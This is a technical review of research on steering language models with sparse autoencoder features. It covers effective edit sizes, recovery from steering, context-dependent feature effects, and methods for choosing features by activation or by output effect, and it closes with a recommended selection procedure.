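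Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this mechanism may explain why steering needs such extreme clamps, because the edit would have to be larger than the next layer can reverse. When they scaled the outputs of whole layers, the reversal began to weaken once the previous layer's output was more than twice its normal size, but they did not test SAE features. Templeton and colleagues' explanation, that a feature normally fires together with related ones, would also account for the large clamps. Comparing GPT-2 with Llama 3 could distinguish the two explanations. If reversal is the main reason for the large clamps, features in GPT-2 should need smaller edits relative to the residual stream than comparable features in Llama 3.

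### Why the useful dose differs between features

A small edit can fail because the model's output hardly changes in the region around an ordinary activation. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gave an early description of such regions. It gradually moved the activation after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed over most of the path, then changed sharply at a boundary. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size.

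These experiments moved the whole activation, so they don't show what happens along a single feature's direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests six kinds of direction, including SAE features. It turns the residual vector toward each direction while keeping its length fixed, to separate the effect of direction from that of size. The paper describes the model's robustness as depending on the direction. It also cites earlier findings that the flat regions are more pronounced when more layers lie between the edit and the measurement, as expected if those layers absorb part of the edit.

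KL divergence normally grows with the square of the edit size, so an edit a tenth as large should have only a hundredth of the effect even without a flat region. A weak response to a small edit therefore doesn't establish that a flat region exists. In a true flat region, the effect stays below this quadratic curve and then rises faster than it. A gradient measured inside such a region could be almost useless for predicting the effect of a larger edit. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) acknowledges this as a possible limitation of its method of training SAEs with gradients.

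Raising and lowering a feature's activation can also have unequal effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites an experiment by Lindsey in which ablating a feature harmed the model's performance significantly more than doubling its activation. Both edits change the activation by the same amount, in opposite directions, so edit size can't explain the difference.

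Large edits can also fail by making the text repetitive or incoherent. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports this result with strong steering and little effect with weak steering. Normalization may be part of the cause. Steering adds the same vector at every position, so a large edit makes the residual vectors point in similar directions. Suppose the vectors at two positions have length 100 and are at right angles. Adding the same edit of size 50 to both, at right angles to each, raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.2. An edit of size 500 raises it to 0.96. After normalization, later layers receive nearly the same vector at every position, so the model is likely to predict the same word repeatedly.

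An edit can cause repetition without being excessive. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that cause repetition. They kept the steering coefficient at 1.5 to 2 times the original activation to avoid a general collapse. Steering some features at this level made the text repetitive, while steering ordinary features did not.

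The useful range for a feature therefore has a lower limit, where the edit starts to change which words the model produces, and an upper limit, where the text breaks down. Suppose the text breaks down at an edit size of about 60 for every feature, and the target word's logit has to rise by 2.0. A feature that raises it by 0.2 per unit works from a size of 10 to about 60. A feature that raises it by 0.02 per unit would need a size of 100, so it has no useful range. In practice the upper limit also varies between features, as the repetition features show.

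McKenzie and colleagues initially chose a steering strength for each feature separately, so that the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. When they applied the same strength to all features instead, some features produced gibberish and others had too little effect.

### Recovery while steering continues

A steered model sometimes starts on the wrong topic, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question, even though the edit is still active. To measure how often this happens, McKenzie and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models 38 questions, such as how to calculate probability, while steering them with features unrelated to the question. A judge model split each response into separate attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt. A response counted as a recovery only if its last attempt scored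 higher than its first.

| Model | Depth of the edit | Responses with a restart | Responses that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 48% | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 0.1% | Below 1% |

None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. In one steered example, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, because the researchers were raising a feature for body positions. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, with a stray reference to an optical law. The judge scored the first attempt at 0 and the second at 75.

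The results don't establish that larger models resist steering better, because only one large model showed the effect and its experiment differed from the others. The edit came earlier in the model, leaving about 47 layers that could alter its effect, compared with 13 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also took the directions from an SAE trained on layer 50 but applied them at layer 33. The count includes only explicit restarts, so a model that gradually returned to the topic without comment would score zero.

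The researchers looked for features involved in the recovery by comparing activations on correct question-answer pairs with activations on shuffled pairs, and found 26 in Llama-3.3-70B. Zero-ablating all 26 during steering lowered the share of responses that restarted from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share that restarted and improved from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they instead ablated random features with similar firing frequency and activation strength, 4.2% of responses restarted and improved, slightly above the baseline but within its margin of error. On 20 new questions, ablating the 26 features reduced recoveries by 30–45%.

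The matched control makes this good evidence that the selected features contribute to the restarts. But nearly three-quarters of the recoveries remained, so either most of the behavior doesn't depend on these features or other parts of the model can replace them. About half of the 26 features fired more on mismatched answers and the rest fired more on correct ones, so together they don't look like a single detector of off-topic text.

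The model seems to restart in response to the off-topic text already in its answer, so the restarts can be explained without assuming that it detects the edit internally. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the opening of an off-topic response, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In the matching steered runs, the model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Steering therefore made the model less likely to restart and less likely to succeed when it did.

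What happens after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers took 447 successful recoveries and used a judge to compare three kinds of steered text:

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered response with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The researchers conclude that recent on-topic words account for only about half of the improvement. However, the comparison probably favors the model's own restarts, because the researchers selected those 447 responses for having improved, while the continuations of supplied openings were new and unselected. Some of the remaining gap may reflect that selection.

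An instruction can strengthen the effect. When instructed to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of responses, and restarted and improved in 14.8%. Prompt wording can therefore affect how well a feature seems to steer the model.

### Effects that change with the context

An edit can have a large effect on every prompt and still look weak on average. If ablating a feature raises a word's logit by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the average change is zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues examined how often a feature's effects agree across contexts. They used three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features each, all at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

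For each feature, they ablated it in up to 64 contexts where it fired and recorded the change in all the logits as one vector, $\Delta_i$. The simplest measure of agreement is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of $n$ contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

$C$ equals 1 if the feature always changes the logits in the same direction. A low value is ambiguous. If the effects in four of eight contexts point one way and the other four point exactly the opposite way, $C$ is −0.14 even though all the effects lie on one line. The researchers therefore also tested whether the effects were opposed, followed a few distinct directions, or varied within a small number of dimensions.

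The paper compared two groups of features. "Value-like" features helped change which country the model assigned to a city. "Pointer-like" features fired on at least 90% of prompts in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a random word that appeared earlier. The table combines some of the paper's categories and leaves out the 45% of selected value-like features that had fewer than eight usable contexts.

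| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Opposed or several distinct directions | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
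| No category fitted | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Hardly any features had one consistent effect, even among those tied to a stable fact, which is a serious problem for the idea that each feature works like a dial for one kind of output. But the many features that fitted no category are not evidence of diffuse effects. The study also kept every effect above numerical zero, so features with very weak effects could seem inconsistent because small disturbances determined the direction of those effects. Hoang and colleagues selected features separately for each task, so some pointer-like features appear more than once in the 239.

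Pointer-like features would be expected to have scattered effects, because a feature that helps the model copy a word should support "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. They can still be essential to the task. In the TopK SAE, ablating nine of them together on a task that required matching words to labels reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine random features with similar firing frequency and strength reduced it only to 93.6%. Steering with these features might therefore strengthen or disrupt copying without making the model write any particular word.

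## Choosing features to steer by firing or by effect

Anyone who wants to steer a model has to pick a few features from a dictionary of thousands. They can pick features that fire more on text with the desired behavior than on other text, or they can edit features and pick the ones that change the output in the right way. Editing tests what the user cares about, but it usually takes far more computation:

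| Screening method | Computation for a dictionary of 16,384 features |
|---|---|
| Firing frequency or strength | One pass over the text covers every feature |
| Attribution | One forward and one backward pass per prompt cover every feature |
| One steered pass on a single prompt | 16,384 steered passes and one unsteered pass |
| 20 instructions at 20 strengths, as in Jørgensen and Hansen | 6.6 million answers |
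| 100 prompts at 8 strengths, as in Khan and colleagues | 13.1 million answers |

Testing every feature in a dictionary in either of the last two ways is impractical, so many methods shortlist features by their firing and then choose among them by the effect of an edit. A good result then reflects both stages together, and is little evidence about firing alone unless the researchers also tried one stage without the other.

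### Features for reasoning

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for "reasoning features" in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They chose features that fire more on reasoning text, then examined the effects of steering with them.

Features chosen this way may only detect words that are common in reasoning text. Suppose "therefore" makes up 0.5% of the tokens in worked solutions and 0.02% in ordinary prose. A feature that only detects this word would fire 25 times as often on reasoning text and would rank near the top of the list.

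In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use token injection to separate the two explanations. They insert words associated with a feature into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature then fires strongly, a few cue words are enough to explain its activity on reasoning text.

Such a result would be evidence against the label, but the feature might still be useful for steering. For example, a feature tied to "wait" might make the model write "wait" and then check its work.

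He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, had more success with a similar starting point. Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes when a prompt asks for it. They took 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and gave each one to the model twice, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to work step by step. With $\mu_k$ for the average activation of feature $k$ when the model is about to write its first token, they ranked features by the size of

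$$\Delta z_k = \mu_k(\text{step by step}) - \mu_k(\text{direct}).$$

They then steered with each top-ranked feature separately on training questions and kept those with a consistently positive effect. In the main test, they told the model to answer directly and raised the chosen feature at the first generated token only. These are the results on new GSM8K questions:

| Model | Direct | Direct, steered | Step by step | Average tokens written, in the same order |
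|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 17, 83, 234 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 12, 53, 268 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 14, 357, 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 32, 141, 421 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 6, 243, 193 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 5, 101, 181 |

These are very large effects for an edit at one token, but they don't establish that the feature carries out reasoning. If the edit makes the model begin with "To find" instead of a number, the model may go on to write its working because that is how such a text continues. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the decoding procedure led to step-by-step answers. Making the unsteered model start with the steered model's first word would show how much of the gain that word explains, though this needn't matter to someone who only wants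 better answers.

The gains didn't extend to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even the step-by-step instruction gave only 15.6–26.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing among four options. Answers from Qwen3-4B averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, so a length limit probably cut many of them off. If the same limit applied on GSM8K, it would have lowered Qwen's step-by-step scores there too, making the shorter steered answers look better by comparison.

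The suppression experiment is harder to interpret than the steering experiment. Subtracting 25 selected features from Qwen3-4B while it worked step by step lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1%. But the model gets 34.5% when it answers directly, so suppression did more than remove the benefit of working step by step. It may have damaged the model generally, or made its answers run on until they reached the length limit, since they grew from 421 to 479 tokens. Suppressing 25 other features of similar strength would help determine which happened.

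### Why the chain-of-thought features worked

He and colleagues used activations to find their candidates, as Galichin and colleagues did. Three features of their procedure probably helped.

The researchers compared the same questions under two instructions, so mathematical vocabulary in the questions can't explain a difference in activation, as it could in a comparison of worked solutions with ordinary prose. The instructions still differ in wording, so the researchers also tried other prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. Requests such as "Solve carefully" activated the feature too, in some cases more strongly than the standard instruction. A prompt that asked for "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but forbade any calculation activated it less than the direct prompt did, which is decent evidence that the feature doesn't simply detect cue words. However, stronger activation did not bring higher accuracy.

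They also measured activations at the point where they planned to intervene. The chosen feature fires most strongly at the start of the answer and then quickly fades. A feature that fires on only the first of 234 tokens has a firing frequency of 0.4% in that answer, and a feature that detects the word "therefore" could easily fire more often. Consistent with this, averaging activations over the whole answer or taking their maximum gave consistently worse candidates.

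CorrSteer, a method by Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), also relies on activations during generation, which it uses to select features by correlation. This should favor output features, which fire just before the words they promote.

Finally, He and colleagues steered with each candidate before choosing one. This step matters because the activation ranking varied between datasets. Their reported overlaps imply that the top 25 candidates from GSM8K shared only five with those from GPQA and four with those from a set of logic puzzles. The feature they selected using GPQA still improved accuracy on the other two sets.

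### Matching features to topics

The best case for choosing features by firing comes from a May 2026 paper by Jørgensen and Hansen, who claim in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature fired, and counted the feature as predicting a tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the best one.

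Let $h$ be the share of posts with the tag that exceed the threshold, and $a$ the share of posts without the tag that do. Their score for a match between feature and tag is a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common the tag is:

$$F = \frac{2h}{2h + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,a + (1-h)}, \qquad \pi_0 = 0.001$$

With this value of $\pi_0$, the false-alarm rate $a$ has a weight of 999. Suppose two features each exceed their threshold on 60% of posts about baseball, but the first also exceeds it on 0.1% of other posts and the second on 1%. The first then scores 0.46 and the second 0.10. Subtracting the two frequencies for each feature would hardly distinguish them, since the differences are 59.9 and 59.0 percentage points.

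They dropped tags with few posts and dropped features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B with these features came close to the published *AxBench* score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method. It scored lower than prompting.

Removing the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference, so most of the pipeline's steering performance came from selecting features by how they fire. In another comparison, the researchers kept each feature's original label from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. The features their pipeline selected still steered better than random ones, even without the output score. This is the most informative result in the paper, because better labels can't explain it. A feature that fires selectively on a topic seems more likely than average to steer toward a topic.

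The claim in the title is less secure. The LoRA score comes from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new tags than with the old labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. The pipeline also looks for the best matches among all features and tags, so a particular concept that someone needs may not be among the 50.

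Firing predicts steering here, though it fails elsewhere, probably because the words already read in a post resemble the words still to come. A post about baseball, for example, keeps returning to baseball. The threshold also requires a feature to fire on at least 5% of a post's tokens, which excludes most detectors of a single word. A feature that passes probably tracks what the passage is about, which helps predict the next word. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a behavior such as refusing a request, because the text that prompts a refusal looks nothing like the refusal.

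### Frequency contrast and the strength a feature needs

Khan and colleagues studied steering for refusal and shortlisted features by the difference in firing frequency between safety-relevant prompts and neutral text. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 75 features passed both this filter and a check on the output. Steering with 73 of them raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points at some coefficient up to 20.

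That is weaker evidence for frequency contrast than it appears, because 59 of the 75 features never fired on the 99 safety-relevant prompts, which came from the same pool that the researchers used for selection. A feature that never fires on the relevant prompts can't have a positive contrast. Presumably too few features had positive scores to fill the 300 shortlist places, so silent ones filled the rest. At least 57 of these silent features could still be steered, so something other than firing must explain why they worked.

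The check on the output may not explain it either, because all 300 features on the Llama-3.1-8B shortlist passed. The check required the absolute changes in all next-token probabilities to add up to at least 0.01, which means moving half a percentage point of probability from some tokens to others. Perhaps a large enough push in any of many directions makes these models refuse more. The paper's two controls shuffle or remove its predictors, and neither steers with random features.

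The study's main question was whether the dictionary itself reveals how much steering a feature needs. For each feature, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbors. They compared this "neighbor density" with the smallest coefficient that produced the 10-point rise:

| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | Rank correlation between density and coefficient |
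|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 of 100 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 of 100 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 of 75 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 of 100 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 of 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 of 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 of 113 | 0.01 |

Outside Qwen3-8B, features in crowded neighborhoods tended to need less steering. The proposed reason is that adding $s$ units of one direction also adds about $sc$ units along a neighbor with cosine similarity $c$, which helps if the neighbor also promotes refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbors of easily steered features did align better with refusal (average cosine similarity 0.129 versus 0.038). But this comparison used the average of the selected features' own directions as the "refusal direction", so it is partly circular.

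Geometric measures take almost no compute, so even a weak signal from them is useful for deciding which features to test first. They can't be used to set the steering coefficient, though. A regression on density and two other measures explained almost none of the variance in the coefficient on new features, only 2.5% in the condition with the strongest correlation.

Geometry also predicted the coefficient needed slightly better than a trial with a small coefficient did. In a wider dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the coefficient needed had a rank correlation of −0.44 with density and −0.34 with the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1. The paper calls this trial an activation-frequency baseline, although it doesn't involve firing frequency. The trial is also noisy, because each answer moves the refusal rate by a full point and the keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals. I expect a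 trial that measures probabilities directly would do better.

### Why the top-ranked features are not the best set

Many methods steer with a hundred or more features at once. They rank features by some statistic of firing, take the top $k$, and add up the decoder directions, each weighted by the feature's average activation. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compares four such rankings, which makes it possible to see whether frequency or strength is the better guide. These are the success rates on two tasks, making text more positive or negative and making it less toxic:

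| Ranking | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Llama-2-7B, toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2% | 62.8% | 38.5% | 62.5% |
| Difference in firing frequency | 47.4% | 73.1% | 47.6% | 72.9% |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.7% | 80.8% | 46.9% | 73.8% |
| Both differences | 45.1% | 72.3% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Mutual information with the behavior | 65.6% | 76.6% | 44.4% | 71.3% |
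| Average difference in activity, no SAE | 45.0% | 67.9% | 42.5% | 70.8% |

Every ranking helped, and nearly all clearly beat the method without an SAE on these tasks. Ranking by frequency did much worse than ranking by mean activation in Llama-2-7B and about as well in Gemma-2-2B. Edit size could explain part of the gap in Llama, because ranking by mean activation favors features that then receive large weights. On a third task, in which the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned, the method without an SAE scored 60.3% in Gemma-2-2B, slightly above all four rankings.

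As the number of features, $k$, rose from 100 to 1,500, success increased quickly at first, then leveled off or fell. In a second test, the researchers kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets beat the original top 100. This shows that better sets exist, but it is limited evidence against the ranking, because about half the random sets would win if features ranked 51 to 100 were no better than the next 50.

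The paper attributes the problem to feature splitting. When a concept is split across several features, some of them may rank low because they fire less, even though they push the output in the same direction. To address this, the paper's method takes features in order of rank and adds each one's nearest neighbors from a larger pool, giving less similar neighbors smaller weights. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, by a median of 1.2 percentage points and at most 4.5. Replacing the neighbors with random features from the pool did worse than the plain top $k$, so the similarity seems to matter.

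The examples don't fit the splitting explanation very well, though. If splitting were the main reason, the closest neighbors should have the most closely related labels. For a top-ranked feature about anger, the neighbors are about profanity and strong negative emotions, but their cosine similarities are only about 0.2. For a feature about differing values in relationships, the nearest neighbors are about women's health at work and programming errors, with similarities of 0.54 and 0.44.

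### Choosing by the change in confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*) trained 90 SAEs on three models and tested whether the SAEs with better labels were also better for steering. The association was weak. In a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher label score also had the higher *AxBench* score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

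To find features that steer, they proposed measuring how an edit changes the model's confidence. They run the model once normally and once with the feature amplified, and take the $k$ most probable next tokens each time. With $p_j$ for their probabilities, the measure is

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}.$$

The paper ranks features by the size of $\Delta C_k$ and ignores its sign, so the ranking doesn't depend on the paper's unreliable interpretation of that sign. The paper treats a lower $C_k$ as higher confidence, which is correct for $k = 1$ but can be wrong for $k = 2$. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give $C_2 = 0.86$, while the more confident 0.9 and 0.05 give 1.55.

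A more serious limitation is that $\Delta C_k$ does not depend on which tokens gain or lose probability. If an edit changes the probabilities of "happy" and "sad" from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.6, $\Delta C_k$ is zero, even though someone steering the model's sentiment might want exactly this change. KL divergence would be above zero. An edit that ruins the output could also score highly on either measure.

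The method still did well on *AxBench*, where the maximum score is 2:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the gains calculated from the averages in this table are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. The higher figure might come from averaging the percentage gains of individual SAEs. Wang and colleagues also divided the ranked features into tiers, measured how well subsets steered, and kept the best subset for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of several noisy results. Like the output score, this filter raises the average by dropping concepts whose features steer badly.

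### Gradients for steering, activations for detection

A gradient can estimate every feature's effect at once. According to *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), the Gradient SAEs of Shu and colleagues (2025) learn their features from activations in the usual way and use output gradients only to rank the features' estimated influence. Weighting an activation by its gradient resembles the attribution formula, $f_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla F)$, so a feature that isn't firing scores zero however well it might steer. For steering by addition, the slope $d_i \cdot \nabla F$ alone is more relevant.

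Drechsel and Herbold compared gradients and activations on 15 tasks in ten models of up to 9 billion parameters. Instead of searching a dictionary, they built one direction for each concept from pairs of words that fit the same context, such as "she" and "he". One direction was the average difference in activity after the model had read each word. Another was the average difference between two gradients, taken just before the word, of the loss for each of them:

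$$D = \nabla_x L(\text{she}) - \nabla_x L(\text{he})$$

They judged each direction by how well it detected the concept and how much steering with it changed the probability of the target word. They only allowed steering strengths that left the model's performance on ordinary text nearly unchanged. If a model's average loss was 3.00, for example, steering could raise it to about 3.04 at most.

Activation differences were best for detection. Gradient differences had about twice the effect on the output that activation differences did, even though both were used to edit the residual stream. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used all layers instead of choosing one. Gradients with respect to the model's weights had the largest effects, but using them means editing the weights.

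The test somewhat favored the gradient methods because it measured the probability of the same kind of word that the gradients targeted. The test also covered only the next token, so it doesn't show that gradient directions are better for steering longer texts.

SAE features had the smallest average effect of the seven methods, about five percentage points. But the researchers had chosen each feature and its layer by how well the feature detected the concept, so the result is evidence against choosing SAE features by detection. It doesn't show how well features chosen by slope would have done. When the researchers selected features from activity just before the target word instead of on it, the average effect rose from 5.0 to 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because this picked out more output features.

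### Training the dictionary on the output

Selecting features would be easier if more of the dictionary affected the output. Braun and colleagues made an early attempt at this in 2024 by training SAEs to preserve GPT-2 small's predictions. These SAEs needed fewer features per token to preserve ordinary predictions, but this doesn't show that their features are better for steering.

*Features that Make a Difference* continued in this direction by using gradients in training. Other successors specify concepts for the dictionary to learn. Drechsel and Herbold describe two such methods by Härle and colleagues. One, from 2024, reserves a feature for a specified concept, and the other, from 2025, encourages particular parts of the dictionary to represent specified concepts. Both avoid the search for a matching feature but require naming the concept before training. Wang and colleagues suggest training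 directly for controllability, so that features need less selection afterward.

### A procedure for choosing features

These results suggest a way to combine the two approaches:

1. **Build matched prompts.** Use the same questions or contexts with and without the desired behavior, as He and colleagues did, so that differences in subject matter don't decide the ranking. Set some prompts aside for the final test.
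2. **Record activations where the model is about to act.** This means the first generated token, or the position just before the target word. Drechsel and Herbold got 50% larger effects from SAE features this way.
3. **Shortlist a few hundred features by firing, and penalize false alarms heavily.** This worked for topics in the Jørgensen and Hansen study. If there is a known target word, add the features with the highest slope, because the silent features in the study by Khan and colleagues show that firing can miss usable ones.
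4. **Steer once with each feature on the shortlist.** Look at which tokens gain probability as well as how much the probabilities change, since $\Delta C_k$ can miss a complete reversal. A few hundred steered passes per prompt are affordable.
5. **Find the right strength for each surviving feature.** The features that Khan and colleagues tested differed widely in the coefficient they needed. Set a limit on the loss on ordinary text, as Drechsel and Herbold did, and discard features that exceed it before they have the desired effect.
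6. **Add features one at a time.** Stop when the score on separate prompts no longer rises. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, using ten times as many features lowered the success rate.
7. **Compare the result with simpler options on the prompts set aside.** Steer with random features at the same edit size, try the average difference in activity without an SAE, and write a prompt that asks for the behavior. Prompting still beat the best SAE features in the Jørgensen and Hansen study, so a user who can change the prompt may not need to steer at all.
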